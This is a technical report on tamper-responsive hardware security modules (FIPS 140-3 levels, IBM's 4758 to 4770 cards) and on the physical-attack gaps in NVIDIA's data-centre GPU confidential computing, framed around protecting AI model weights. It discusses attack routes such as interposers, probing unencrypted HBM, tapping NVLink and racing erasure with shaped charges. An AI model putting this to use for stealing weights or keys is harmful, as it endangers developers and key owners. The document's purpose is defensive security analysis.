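# Hardware security modules and AI accelerators: protection against physical attack

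## Tamper response and the four physical security levels of FIPS 140-3

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that stores and uses cryptographic keys inside a physically protected boundary. Banks use HSMs to authorize card payments, and certificate authorities use them to sign the certificates that identify websites. The best-protected HSMs contain sensors that detect attempts to open them and circuits that erase the keys before an intruder can read them. One example is the IBM 4769, a card that plugs into a server. According to *Certificate #4079* (2021) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the card does its sensitive work within a "tamper responding hardware boundary".

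Servers that run AI models generally have no such response, even though they hold the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Much of what a developer spends on a frontier model goes into producing them, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Usually nothing happens when somebody opens the server. Some servers have a switch under the lid that logs the event, but they rarely erase anything in response.

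An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), together with its memory. Its package is the sealed unit that holds the silicon dies and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store model weights during use. The manufacturer mounts the package on a circuit board.

Accelerators do have another kind of security feature, the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that keeps code and data from the machine's own operator and software. A TEE usually comes with attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. A remote customer can check this statement before sending anything confidential. According to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), an international standard for cryptographic devices, the record behind such a statement can contain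 hash values of software and firmware, configuration settings, registers and fuse values. These mostly describe the chip's digital state, so they can all be correct while a wire soldered to the board next to the chip carries signals to an attacker, unless a sensor detects the wire.

### Tamper evidence, resistance and response

An intrusion into a tamper-evident device leaves traces that an inspector can see. A simple example is a numbered adhesive seal across the seam of a case. The seal does not keep an attacker out, and it helps only if someone later checks it and knows what an intact seal looks like.

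Tamper resistance makes intrusion slow and difficult. Some manufacturers fill a device with hard epoxy resin, a technique called potting, so that an attacker has to grind away or dissolve the resin without destroying the circuits underneath. An attacker with enough time and a few spare devices to practise on may learn to do this.

A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and acts on it, usually by erasing secrets. Engineers call the erasure zeroization if nobody can recover the secrets afterwards. IBM's HSMs, for instance, surround their electronics with a tamper mesh, a dense pattern of conductors, and erase their keys when something cuts it. The device must have power to respond even in storage or transit, which normally means a battery. A lid switch that only writes to a log detects an intrusion but does not respond to it. ISO/IEC (2015), a technical specification on physical attacks,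 also separates the two, covering detection sensors and tamper response under different headings.

The harm from relying on tamper evidence alone depends on the secret. A bank that finds a broken seal on an HSM can revoke the keys inside and issue new ones, so even late discovery limits the damage. An AI developer has no way to revoke model weights that have been copied from a server. However, erasure is less disruptive for the developer than for many HSM owners. A server rarely holds the only copy of the weights, so after a false alarm the developer loses some computing time and has to reload them. If an HSM erases a key that has no backup, its owner may lose access to everything the key protected.

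### Who attacks, and at which point

Physical attackers differ in how long they have access and how much effort they can put in. A maintenance technician may have a few minutes with a machine that must keep running, or at least look untouched afterwards. That is enough time to plug in a device or swap a part, and perhaps to fit a small board prepared elsewhere. The technician's main constraint is the risk of being discovered, so a seal or a lid switch that logs each opening can deter an attack.

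A thief who takes the machine away cares much less about leaving traces, so seals are nearly useless, and the attack can continue for days with ordinary workshop tools. But unplugging the machine cuts power to its working memory, which loses its contents within seconds or minutes, or more slowly if the chips are cooled. The thief still has the data on the machine's drives and in permanent storage on its chips, including any keys stored there that decrypt the drives. Battery-backed tamper response is largely meant for this kind of theft.

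A laboratory with months to spend can take a chip's package apart, thin the silicon and place microscopic probes on individual wires. It can buy identical devices and ruin several of them while it works out a method. The 2015 ISO/IEC specification lists techniques that designers have to consider, including machining, energy attacks, manipulation of environmental conditions and shaped charges. A shaped charge is an explosive that cuts in a narrow jet, and an attacker might use one because it is fast enough that it may destroy the erasure circuit before that circuit has finished. A thief can also work with a laboratory by delivering a stolen machine to it.

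The difficulty of a physical attack depends on where it is made as well as who makes it. Data travels between chips through cables, connectors and the copper traces of a circuit board, all of which an attacker can reach by opening the case. An interposer, a small board placed between two parts such as memory and its socket, can read or change the signals there without tampering with the chips themselves. If the chips encrypt what they send, the attacker has to find a weakness in the encryption or in how the system uses it. Attacks inside a chip need much better equipment and are more likely to destroy the target, but they can reach data after the chip has decrypted it. An enclosure around a whole server would cover the cables and boards, which protection built into a single chip leaves exposed.

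An attacker can sometimes derive a key without opening the device, by measuring its power consumption, its electromagnetic emissions or the time it takes to complete an operation. US certification rules cover these non-invasive attacks in a requirement area separate from physical security, so a high physical security level does not by itself mean that a device is protected against them.

### What the four levels require

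Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that carry out encryption and hold keys. It applies to systems that protect sensitive but unclassified information. Independent accredited laboratories test the modules. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs jointly with the Canadian government, reviews the laboratories' reports and decides whether each module meets the standard. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the standard took effect on 22 September 2019 and the programme could accept submissions under it from September 2020.

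FIPS 140-3 contains few technical requirements of its own. It refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which defines four security levels in each of 11 areas, including physical security. NIST says the levels cover settings from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location, and data from low-value administrative records to life-protecting information. A higher level therefore suits a place where the owner can rely less on guards and locked doors.

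**Level 1** requires production-grade components. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to the standard, adds that they need standard passivation, the thin protective layer manufacturers normally put over silicon. Level 1 doesn't require anything that makes the device harder to open or shows that someone has opened it.

**Level 2** adds tamper evidence and requires an opaque covering or enclosure, so that an attacker cannot study the internal construction without leaving traces. This would deter a technician who has to worry about a later inspection, but not a thief.

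**Level 3** is the first level that requires a response to tampering. The module needs a strong enclosure or coating, and it must detect tampering at removable covers and doors. When it does, it should immediately erase its unprotected secrets. The design must also resist direct probing through openings, such as with a thin tool pushed through a ventilation slot. Level 3 doesn't require sensors elsewhere, so an attacker who cuts through a solid wall is slowed by its strength but may never trigger the erasure.

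**Level 4** extends detection and response to the entire enclosure, so a drill should trigger erasure wherever it enters. Test laboratories call this a detection and response envelope. The module must also protect itself against fault induction, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example with a brief drop in voltage, hoping to make it skip a security check or produce a faulty result that reveals part of a key.

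Levels 3 and 4 also require protection against abnormal temperature and voltage. Cold can preserve memory contents that would otherwise fade, and unstable power can make circuits misbehave. At Level 3, a manufacturer can choose either environmental failure protection or environmental failure testing. Protection uses circuits that detect abnormal voltage or temperature and shut the module down or erase its secrets. In testing, a laboratory pushes the module beyond its normal range and checks that it stays secure. Level 4 requires the protective circuits.

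*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) describes how NIST wants laboratories to check some of this. The protective circuits must measure conditions continuously. If a manufacturer opts for testing, the laboratory cools the module from its normal temperature range until it shuts down or erases its secrets, then repeats the test by heating it. The laboratory must also check the hardness of enclosures, coatings and potting at both ends of the manufacturer's intended temperature range for operation, storage and distribution. A resin that is hard at room temperature may turn brittle in a freezer or soft in an oven.

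According to Schaffer, a module is allowed to respond to abnormal temperature or voltage by either shutting down or erasing its keys. A module that only shuts down may still hold its keys in battery-backed memory, where only the enclosure and its tamper sensors protect them.

The rules on zeroization are stricter. The manufacturer must explain which secrets the module erases and why the erasure is too fast for an attacker to exploit. The tester then triggers an erasure and tries to perform cryptographic operations with each old key. Schaffer puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer and tells testers to demand more information if anything is uncertain. Secrets that the module stores encrypted are exempt, because destroying their decryption key has the same effect.

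This exemption would matter a great deal for an AI server, because overwriting hundreds of gigabytes of weights takes longer than overwriting a single key. A server that stored its weights encrypted could make them useless by erasing only the key, which is a few dozen bytes. Weights in HBM are harder to clear if the accelerator keeps them there unencrypted while it computes, and the standard doesn't specify what should happen to them. Its erasure rules apply to "sensitive security parameters", meaning keys, passwords and other data on which the module's own security depends. Model weights would be data that the module protects, so a designer could meet the zeroization rules and still have to work out separately how to clear the accelerator's memory.

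### What changed from FIPS 140-2

FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2, under which many HSMs on the market were certified, but kept the same basic sequence of physical levels. The table below compares the two versions, using summaries of FIPS 140-2 by the HSM manufacturer Utimaco (2021) and of FIPS 140-3 by the test laboratory atsec (2019).

| Level | FIPS 140-2 | FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade equipment | Production-grade components |
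| 2 | Locks or tamper evidence | Tamper evidence; opaque covering or enclosure |
| 3 | Detection and response for covers and doors | Detection and response for covers and doors; strong enclosure or coating; protection from direct probing; environmental failure protection or testing |
| 4 | Detection and response envelope; environmental failure protection and testing | Detection and response envelope; environmental failure protection; mitigation of fault injection |

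The summaries are brief, so some of the extra wording in the right-hand column reflects a fuller description more than a new rule. The clearest changes are to the treatment of abnormal temperature and voltage, which the older standard addressed only at Level 4 and the new one addresses from Level 3, and the addition of protection against fault induction at Level 4. AMD's guide also mentions two smaller changes. The requirement for uniquely numbered or otherwise identifiable seals now applies at Level 3, and tamper-evident material that hides the interior may be opaque or translucent to visible light.

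The levels also differ, at least nominally, in how they treat non-invasive attacks. According to atsec's summary, modules at Levels 3 and 4 are tested on their defences against these attacks, using metrics set in an annex that each national programme can adapt. NIST published its version of the annex in March 2020 and a draft revision in August 2021. The revision was still marked as a draft in NIST's list of documents, last updated in November 2025.

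FIPS 140-3 still uses the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, although ISO/IEC published a third edition in February 2025 that cancels and replaces it. The new edition rewords and rearranges the requirements, adds some and removes others, and has a new annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. The original announcement in the Federal Register (2019) tied FIPS 140-3 to the 2012 edition, and Schaffer's test requirements specify the same edition with corrections from 2015. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* page, updated on 13 April 2026, still refers to the 2012 edition. A manufacturer that designs a product to the 2025 edition therefore cannot assume that it has met the American requirements.

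### Boundaries and overall levels

A certificate applies to whatever lies within the cryptographic boundary, which the manufacturer draws around everything the security claims cover. Under Schaffer's requirements, the manufacturer of a hardware module must identify the circuit boards, processors, memory, power supplies, enclosures, connectors and firmware that belong to the module. The manufacturer also supplies a block diagram that marks the boundary and labels each connection with the type of information it carries. The laboratory checks that the diagram is complete and accurate, but does not decide whether the manufacturer should have included more of the surrounding machine.

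The validated module can be much smaller than the product a customer buys. Thales TCT, another HSM vendor, gives the example of a server that performs cryptographic operations but whose validated module is only a card inside it. The card may erase its keys if someone attacks it, but the rest of the server is no better protected than any other. A manufacturer can even exclude parts within the enclosure from its security claims. The ENFORCER, for example, is a complete server in a Level 4 enclosure, but its security claims don't cover the server board. To find out what a certificate covers, a buyer has to read the module's security policy, the public document that describes the boundary and the rules for operating the module.

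AMD sells a security monitor for its Zynq chips that watches the debugging port, can erase a key in battery-backed memory and accepts signals from additional tamper sensors. But AMD says the company that builds the chip into a product is responsible for coatings and enclosures. Responsibility would probably be divided the same way for an accelerator. Its maker could provide an input for tamper signals and a fast way to erase keys, but someone else would have to build the enclosure that generates the signal.

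A module's overall level can also differ from its physical level, because each of the 11 areas receives its own rating and the overall level is the lowest of them. For example, Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*, a copy of a record from 2000 under the older FIPS 140-1, shows an overall Level 3 for the IBM 4758-023. Several areas, including the module's interfaces and its handling of roles and services, reached Level 4, while physical security reached Level 3 with additional environmental protection and testing.

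A module's physical security level can also be higher than its overall level. In late November 2026, NIST's *IUT List*, which names modules that laboratories are currently testing, included an Apple module labeled "SL2/PHY3", meaning overall Level 2 and physical Level 3. Such an entry shows the levels the vendor is aiming for, since the CMVP has not yet received a test report. For a hardware device, an overall Level 4 normally implies a physical Level 4, but at lower overall levels the physical rating has to be looked up.

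Certificates also cover only specific versions of a module. The one for the IBM 4769 covers combinations of six hardware part numbers and two firmware versions. Some certificates add a condition on use. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for the newer IBM 4770, applies only to a module "operated in FIPS mode". ISO/IEC warns that conformity with 19790 does not ensure that a module is secure, or that its protection is adequate for the owner of the data. The catalogue entry from ANSI, the American standards institute, carries the same warning for the 2012 edition, which the US programme uses. A Level 4 certificate is good evidence that a laboratory examined a particular design against a demanding list of requirements, but it is not a measure of how long that design would hold out against a well-funded laboratory with several samples.

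### Which certificates are current

FIPS 140-2 certificates are no longer current. NIST's main page for the programme, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, had announced that the remaining ones would move to a historical list after 21 September 2026. The IBM 4770's FIPS 140-2 certificate, at Level 4, listed that date as its sunset date while it was still active. By 24 November 2026, the IBM 4769's FIPS 140-2 certificate, also at Level 4, was marked "Historical", with sunsetting as the stated reason.

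The change mainly affects procurement. NIST tells federal agencies not to include historical modules in new purchases, but lets them keep using the ones they have if their own risk assessment supports it. The mesh and erasure circuits inside an IBM 4769 work as they did before September, so analysts can still cite the card as proof that tamper response is practical, but not as an example of a currently validated module.

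The change makes older tallies of Level 4 devices unreliable, because many of those tallies consist largely of FIPS 140-2 certificates. The authoritative source for a new count is NIST's *Validated Modules*, a searchable database that covers FIPS 140-1, 140-2 and 140-3. The count should include active FIPS 140-3 certificates for hardware at overall Level 4, plus any for hardware with a lower overall level but a physical security rating of 4. Vendors' marketing is a poor substitute for the database, because a product page does not establish which hardware and firmware a certificate covers or whether it is still active. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, for example, presents the company's CSe-Series as validated at Level 4. Without a search of NIST's database, the number of hardware modules that hold FIPS 140-3 Level 4 today remains unconfirmed.

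## IBM's cryptographic coprocessors: how a sealed module detects intrusion and erases its keys

IBM has sold sealed cryptographic cards since 1997, and its public security policies explain how they respond to tampering. The first card, the 4758, earned the world's first Level 4 certificate in November 1998, according to IBM (2000), the security policy for a later model of the card. Several generations followed, and as of July 2026 IBM listed the 4770 as the newest, for its z16 and z17 mainframes and some ordinary servers.

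IBM wanted the cards to run programs as well as store keys. Smith and Weingart (1999), who helped design the 4758, described it in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* as a general-purpose computer that could run a program safely even when the person holding the card would profit from tampering with it. An AI developer who puts model weights in another company's data centre has much the same problem, but needs far more computing power than the 4758's 66 MHz processor could provide.

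### From the circuit board outwards

The processors, memory and cryptographic circuits sit on a board at the centre of the module. In the 4758, an aluminium shield enclosed the board, a tamper mesh surrounded the shield, and potting resin covered the mesh. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher whose group spent years attacking the card, described these layers in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of his textbook.

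The mesh was a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors. IBM formed the conductors within the plastic and potted the sheet in a chemically similar resin. An attacker who cut into the resin had trouble finding the conductors, let alone connecting a wire around them to hide a break. A solvent strong enough to remove the resin would probably damage the sheet too.

Earlier designs were weaker. The first HSMs had lid switches that cut the power to the key memory when someone opened the case. Manufacturers later added light and tilt sensors, but a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. In the mid-1980s, IBM built a prototype called µABYSS with fine wire wound loosely through epoxy. An attacker could slowly sandblast away the epoxy to expose the wires, then bridge them before cutting through.

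The aluminium shield blocks electromagnetic signals that could reveal what the card is computing. A slot cut in the shield might act as an antenna, so IBM put the shield inside the mesh, where an attacker would have to get through the mesh first to cut one.

The sensors also monitor temperature and voltage. The 4770's security policy (IBM, 2023) distinguishes a "soft tamper", which holds the card in reset until conditions return to normal, from a "hard tamper", which permanently erases the card's secrets. The table gives the approximate thresholds.

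| Condition | Card stops but keeps its secrets | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0°C | Below −38°C |
| High temperature | Above 83°C | Above 90°C |
| Low voltage, 5 V supply | Below 4.76 V | – |
| High voltage, 5 V supply | Above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| High voltage, 3.3 V supply and battery | – | Above 4.2 V |
| Low battery | – | Below 2.4 V |

An unusually fast change in temperature also counts as a hard tamper. In the older 4765, IBM combined sensors on the chips with others elsewhere in the module, so that an attacker could not avoid detection by cooling only one part.

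It is less clear whether IBM's modules detect ionising radiation, which can burn data into memory chips so that the data may survive an attempt to erase it. IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* lists radiation among the attacks that the 4758's design should detect. The 4770's policy gives thresholds only for temperature and voltage, and IBM (2021), the installation manual for the 4769, states that the card has no X-ray sensor. Owners can therefore take the 4769 through an airport scanner, but an attacker could probably also X-ray it to plan where to drill.

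### What happens when a drill hits the mesh

If a thief unplugs a 4770 and drills into it, the battery still powers the monitoring circuit and a small memory. A circuit of this kind typically passes a tiny current through the mesh and checks the resulting voltages. The resistance jumps if the drill cuts a conductor and falls if it presses two together. Either change moves a voltage outside its expected range, and the tamper controller starts the erasure.

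The controller overwrites the most sensitive memory with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond. It also clears the card's other battery-backed memory and the buffers that carry data in and out. The hardware does this without using the main firmware, so a crashed or malicious program can't delay it. Once the secrets are gone, the card can no longer complete its startup sequence.

A drill that advances one millimetre per second moves about a thousandth of a millimetre in a millisecond, so it cannot reach the memory before the card erases it. The jet from a shaped charge can travel several kilometres per second and would cross a few centimetres in roughly ten microseconds. According to the policy for the 4765 (IBM, 2012), the card erases its most critical memory "within microseconds", so the jet could reach the memory at about the same time as the erasure. The memory chip would also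 have to remain readable after the explosion.

IBM has changed how the erasure works. The 4758 "crowbarred" its memory, shorting the power supply so that the contents were lost. But Anderson notes that static memory below about −20°C can keep its contents for several seconds without power, and for minutes at liquid-nitrogen temperature. A design that erases memory this way therefore depends heavily on its temperature sensors. The 4765 and 4770 actively overwrite their most important memory, which makes cooling less useful to an attacker.

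Memory can also retain traces of a key that has stayed in the same place for years. Anderson describes a security module in which about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values at power-up, which was enough to recover the master keys. To prevent this, the 4765 periodically inverts the bits in its key memory, so no cell holds the same value for long.

### Why erasing one key is enough

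The fast-erasing memory is small, and the card stores most of what it protects elsewhere. The 4770, for example, proves its identity with a private key that it keeps in ordinary flash memory, encrypted under a second key that exists only in the fast-erasing memory. A hard tamper erases the second key, so a thief who then reads all of the flash will find only ciphertext.

This also avoids having to erase the flash, which is slow and unreliable. Anderson reports that in 2005 Sergei Skorobogatov, another Cambridge researcher, recovered data from flash memory in microcontrollers even after it had been erased several times.

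The same method protects keys outside the card. A bank may have many thousands of keys, and the 4770 can encrypt each of them under a wrapping key and hand it to the host server to store. When the bank needs one, the server sends the encrypted key back with its request. The card decrypts the key internally, performs the operation and returns the result. If the card erases the wrapping key, a thief can't use any copy of the stored keys. Smith and Weingart described this in 1999 as a way to extend secure storage beyond the battery-backed memory, of which the 4758 Model 2 had only 32 kilobytes.

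A key hierarchy doesn't protect data that the card has already decrypted, including the keys in use, which sit in working memory. In its policy for the 4765, IBM assumed that this memory would lose its contents within milliseconds of losing power, although Anderson gives a figure of several seconds for modern working memory. According to the 4770's policy, the newer card clears its working memory as part of the tamper response.

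### Why the module must sense while unplugged

If the sensors needed mains power, anyone who handled the card in a warehouse or delivery van could open it without detection. Smith and Weingart worried about an attacker who opens a card, modifies it and reassembles it well enough to fool a trained analyst. They also noted that the person unpacking the card usually lacks the skill to inspect it, and may be the attacker.

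IBM switches on the tamper circuits in the factory and never switches them off. Before shipping, it also gives each card a private key and issues a certificate for that key. The card signs messages with the key to show that it is genuine. Opening the card in transit should trigger the sensors and destroy the key, so a valid signature is evidence that the card came from IBM and that its enclosure is intact. Attestation from an AI accelerator is not normally tied to an enclosure in this way.

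When someone removes a 4765 from its slot, the card only records the removal, and its software can then erase the secrets or keep them. Owners who don't want secrets to leave the building can also pull a wire on the outside of the module, which disconnects the battery and erases the secrets.

### What this costs the owner

The battery needs regular attention because the card cannot distinguish a neglected battery from one an attacker has drained. The 4769 uses two coin cells and warns when their voltage drops below 2.75 V. Cells of this type typically hold about one ampere-hour each. For a pair to last five years in storage, the monitor and memory together could draw only about 45 microamps on average. A server enclosure could hold a bigger battery, but it would also have a much larger mesh to monitor.

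To replace the cells, the owner removes the 4769 from the server and connects a USB cable to supply backup power before taking out the old cells. If the cable comes loose while the cells are out, the card erases its memory and never works again.

Cold during shipping can also make a card erase itself. IBM's data sheet for the 4770 allows temperatures between −34°C and 60°C in transit, and between 1°C and 60°C in storage. The cold limit for erasure is −38°C with a tolerance of three degrees, so a card could erase itself at −35°C, one degree below the shipping limit. According to Anderson, aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so IBM ships the cards in insulated boxes with gel packs. Anderson's group bought cryptographic modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived, though he doesn't say what caused each failure. The older 4764 had a minimum shipping temperature of −15°C, according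 to IBM.

Nobody can repair the electronics inside a sealed module without triggering the tamper response. A false alarm permanently disables the card, just as a real attack does. IBM's early cards had a command that let the factory revive a wiped card, though it could not recover the lost secrets. By 2000, IBM did not offer this for production cards. It removed the function from the 4765, partly because revival required the card to keep additional secrets after an attack. Customers can back up their keys or clone them to another HSM, so in a false alarm they usually lose only the card and face some disruption.

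Permanent destruction would be much harder to accept for an AI server, because the enclosure would contain several expensive accelerators. Its designers would have good reason to bring back something like the old revival function. After an alarm, the server would erase its keys, and an authorised facility could inspect it and install new ones. This facility would become a target, since anyone who controlled it could certify a modified machine as intact.

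### Power and heat

The 4758 typically drew 7.2 watts, and the 4770 draws at most 23.44 watts. This is low enough for air to cool the sealed module without openings in it. IBM requires air to flow over the outside of the 4770 at 300 feet per minute, or about 1.5 metres per second. The data sheet doesn't describe how heat travels inside the module, but it has to pass through solid material to reach the outer surface, where air from the server's fans carries it away.

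If the airflow fails, the card has some protection against destroying itself. It goes into reset at about 83°C, which should reduce the heat it produces before it reaches the erasure threshold at 90°C.

A rough calculation suggests why heat is manageable for an HSM. Suppose all the heat passes through a one-millimetre layer of ordinary urethane, with a thermal conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre-kelvin, over an area of 60 square centimetres. The temperature difference across the layer would be about 20°C at 23.44 watts, but more than 800°C at 1,000 watts, which is typical of a large AI accelerator. These dimensions are only illustrative, and some resins conduct heat several times better. Still, wrapping an accelerator in the same materials would not be enough. Its designers would also need a metal path or liquid cooling that crosses the mesh, and a way to protect the crossing points.

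### Physical attacks

Attackers have physically defeated cheaper devices, including some with live sensors. In 2018, Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose the chip of a Vasco Digipass 270, a small battery-powered device with wires embedded in epoxy, while its circuit was running. This confirmed that someone with good laboratory technique can defeat wires in epoxy, the weakness IBM had tried to fix with its later meshes.

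Payment terminals have a poor record as well. Anderson describes some that attackers could compromise "trivially", which led to counterfeit cards and manipulated transactions. The attackers didn't necessarily get through a mesh, because an attacker may intercept card data at a point that the mesh doesn't cover. Among HSMs, Anderson found a "huge gap" between Levels 3 and 4 under the older versions of FIPS 140, and says that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM's range had a similar division, as the Level 3 version of the 4758 relied mainly on a contact under the cover instead of a mesh.

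The best evidence for the Level 4 design is that Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into breaking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 and never worked out how to defeat its hardware. He also says that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack. The most recent HSM attack he describes dates from 2019, and he describes no physical break of a Level 4 module.

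This suggests that a skilled university group with several years to spend would struggle to get through such a mesh. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence agency, which would have more money, more cards to test and no reason to publish a success. Few outsiders are likely to try, since every failed attempt can ruin a card. The evidence also comes from the 4758, so it applies to newer cards only so far as they share its design. Anderson considered the 4765 largely unchanged apart from fixes for bugs his group had found, but independent attacks on the 4770 would be better evidence than this similarity.

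IBM advertises protection against non-invasive (side-channel) attacks in its data sheet for the 4770, but the card's security policy lists no mechanisms under "Mitigation of other attacks", the heading where FIPS 140-2 put such defences. The Level 4 certificate therefore doesn't support that claim.

### Attacks through the software interface

The successful attacks on high-end HSMs that Anderson describes exploited their software. Most banks that used the 4758 ran an IBM application called the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) on it. Anderson and his colleague Mike Bond found that someone with access to the host server could make the card leak PINs or keys by sending it a series of commands that its software allowed, which left the sensors nothing to detect. Many of these flaws came from the need to stay compatible with older banking equipment, and most competing HSMs were worse.

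Other manufacturers had similar problems. Bond and two colleagues reverse-engineered the software of the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3 and found a way to authorise the export of its keys. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a memory error in a Gemalto HSM by testing the emulator that came with its development kit. They then exploited the error on a real device to install their own firmware, which could download all the secrets.

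The 4758's Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the basic software that loads and checks other programs, but not applications such as CCA. The 4770's policy also covers the operating system and one application, though not CCA. Even so, an enclosure can't prevent an authorised program from giving away the data it handles. Many banks have responded by restricting access to their HSMs, and some companies now sell firewalls for this purpose. Similarly, a mesh around a server won't help if an attacker can copy model weights through the server's normal software.

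## NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs: what the package protects and what it leaves open

IBM's cards detect an intruder and erase their keys. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs rely instead on encryption and on how hard it is to open a chip without breaking it. NVIDIA first offered a full TEE, which it calls confidential computing, on the Hopper-generation H100. It has developed the feature through the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

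The operator of a rented server usually has physical access to it, so it matters which physical attacks NVIDIA tries to stop. The company's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The basic attacks are interposers on connections such as PCIe, the standard link between a server's main processor (CPU) and its GPUs, and DDR, the standard type of working memory beside the CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) keeps the same scope for Blackwell.

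Neither white paper defines a sophisticated attack. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM and Ohio State University, gives the example of opening the package to probe the HBM or the connections inside. The researchers spent much of their study working out how the H100's TEE operates, because NVIDIA publishes few details. NVIDIA draws the line roughly at the edge of the package, assuming that attackers can tap the wires outside but not the ones inside.

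### What confidential mode encrypts

The H100 protects data in this way only if someone turns on confidential mode. With the mode off, the encryption and access restrictions are inactive, and the server's administrators can read the GPU's memory through ordinary software.

With the mode on, the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, an isolated software environment whose memory the CPU encrypts. NVIDIA relies on Intel's or AMD's technology for the virtual machine. When it starts, the NVIDIA driver inside it and the GPU agree on a secret and derive a set of keys from it.

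The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so data passes through a shared area called a bounce buffer. To load model weights, the driver encrypts them and puts them in the buffer. The GPU copies the encrypted weights across PCIe, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Results travel back the same way.

The encryption method, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, also attaches a tag to each message. If an attacker alters the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it. Both ends keep a counter that changes with every message, so a message that an attacker records and resends also fails the check. Someone with an interposer on the PCIe connection can see when data moves and roughly how much, but not the weights.

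Gu and colleagues tested an H100 and found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left most of the accompanying metadata readable in shared memory. An attacker could change some of that metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The timing of some transfers also revealed their approximate size. None of these weaknesses exposed model weights, but part of NVIDIA's software is closed-source, so the researchers could not check how it protects everything it sends.

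Protection against DDR interposers depends on the CPU's memory encryption, not on the GPU. Researchers have defeated this encryption with inexpensive interposers. An attacker who defeats it may obtain the virtual machine's secrets, including the keys the virtual machine shares with the GPU.

### Why NVIDIA leaves HBM unencrypted

Once the weights arrive, the H100 keeps them decrypted in HBM. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, explains that the GPU protects this memory through access control alone. A firewall inside the chip stops the host server from reading the protected region, which can take up about 90% of the memory. The firewall is effective against software, but it can't stop someone who has attached a probe to the memory's wires.

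NVIDIA reasons that almost nobody can attach such a probe. An interposer fits between a DDR memory module and its socket, but HBM has no socket. The stacks sit millimetres from the GPU die, and the H100 connects to them through 5,120 microscopic data wires. An attacker would have to open the package, reach these wires and read them at full speed without stopping the chip. Gu and colleagues note that the dense layers of a modern package make permanent damage likely, and call the attack highly impractical.

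The argument is strong against a technician with a few minutes and weaker against a laboratory that can buy the same GPU and practise. Skorobogatov's attack on the Digipass showed that a skilled person can sometimes expose a chip while it is running, although that device was far simpler and used almost no power. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so the attacker would also have to keep it cool with its package open. The need for cooling makes the attack much harder, but it is not a tamper response, and the GPU has no documented way to detect an attack that succeeds.

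NVIDIA treats memory differently when the wires leave the package. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition uses separate memory chips mounted on the circuit board, where an attacker could reach the connections. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that, in confidential mode, this GPU encrypts traffic to and from the external memory. NVIDIA can therefore build memory encryption that runs at more than a terabyte per second, though HBM is several times faster.

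### NVLink traffic between GPUs

Many large models don't fit on one GPU, so a typical server spreads them over eight. The GPUs exchange data through NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and a set of switch chips. For eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance.

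The 2025 white paper says that NVLink traffic is unencrypted in this mode. NVLink wires run outside the package, so this is an exception to NVIDIA's usual dividing line. In 2023, Nertney named both NVLink and PCIe as connections that an attacker might tap, and wrote that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. The equivalent passage in the white paper mentions only PCIe.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise NVLink data but describes several obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it may be hard to get. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert the equipment, which might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice errors or slower performance.

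These obstacles would deter most technicians, but a well-funded laboratory could prepare a modified board in advance. Signal errors are also an unreliable sign of tampering, because users may blame them on faulty hardware. Anyone who relies on this mode needs to control physical access to the server.

What an attacker would learn by tapping NVLink depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. When a model answers questions, each GPU often keeps its own share of the weights and sends only intermediate results to the others. Those results can reveal information about users' prompts, and a large enough collection might help an attacker work out some of the weights. During training, GPUs often send each other the weights themselves, so a tap could capture them directly.

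### Keys, secure boot and memory clearing

The H100 has several other protections that resemble parts of an HSM. The table shows what each does and what sets it off.

| Protection | What it does | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Proves that the GPU is genuine | None; NVIDIA burns the key into the chip's fuses during manufacturing |
| Secure boot | Allows only firmware signed by NVIDIA to run | Startup or reset |
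| Debug restrictions | Disable the JTAG debugging port and limit what the server's management chip can read | Confidential mode |
| Key loss | Destroys the keys the GPU shares with the virtual machine | Reset, or shutdown of the virtual machine |
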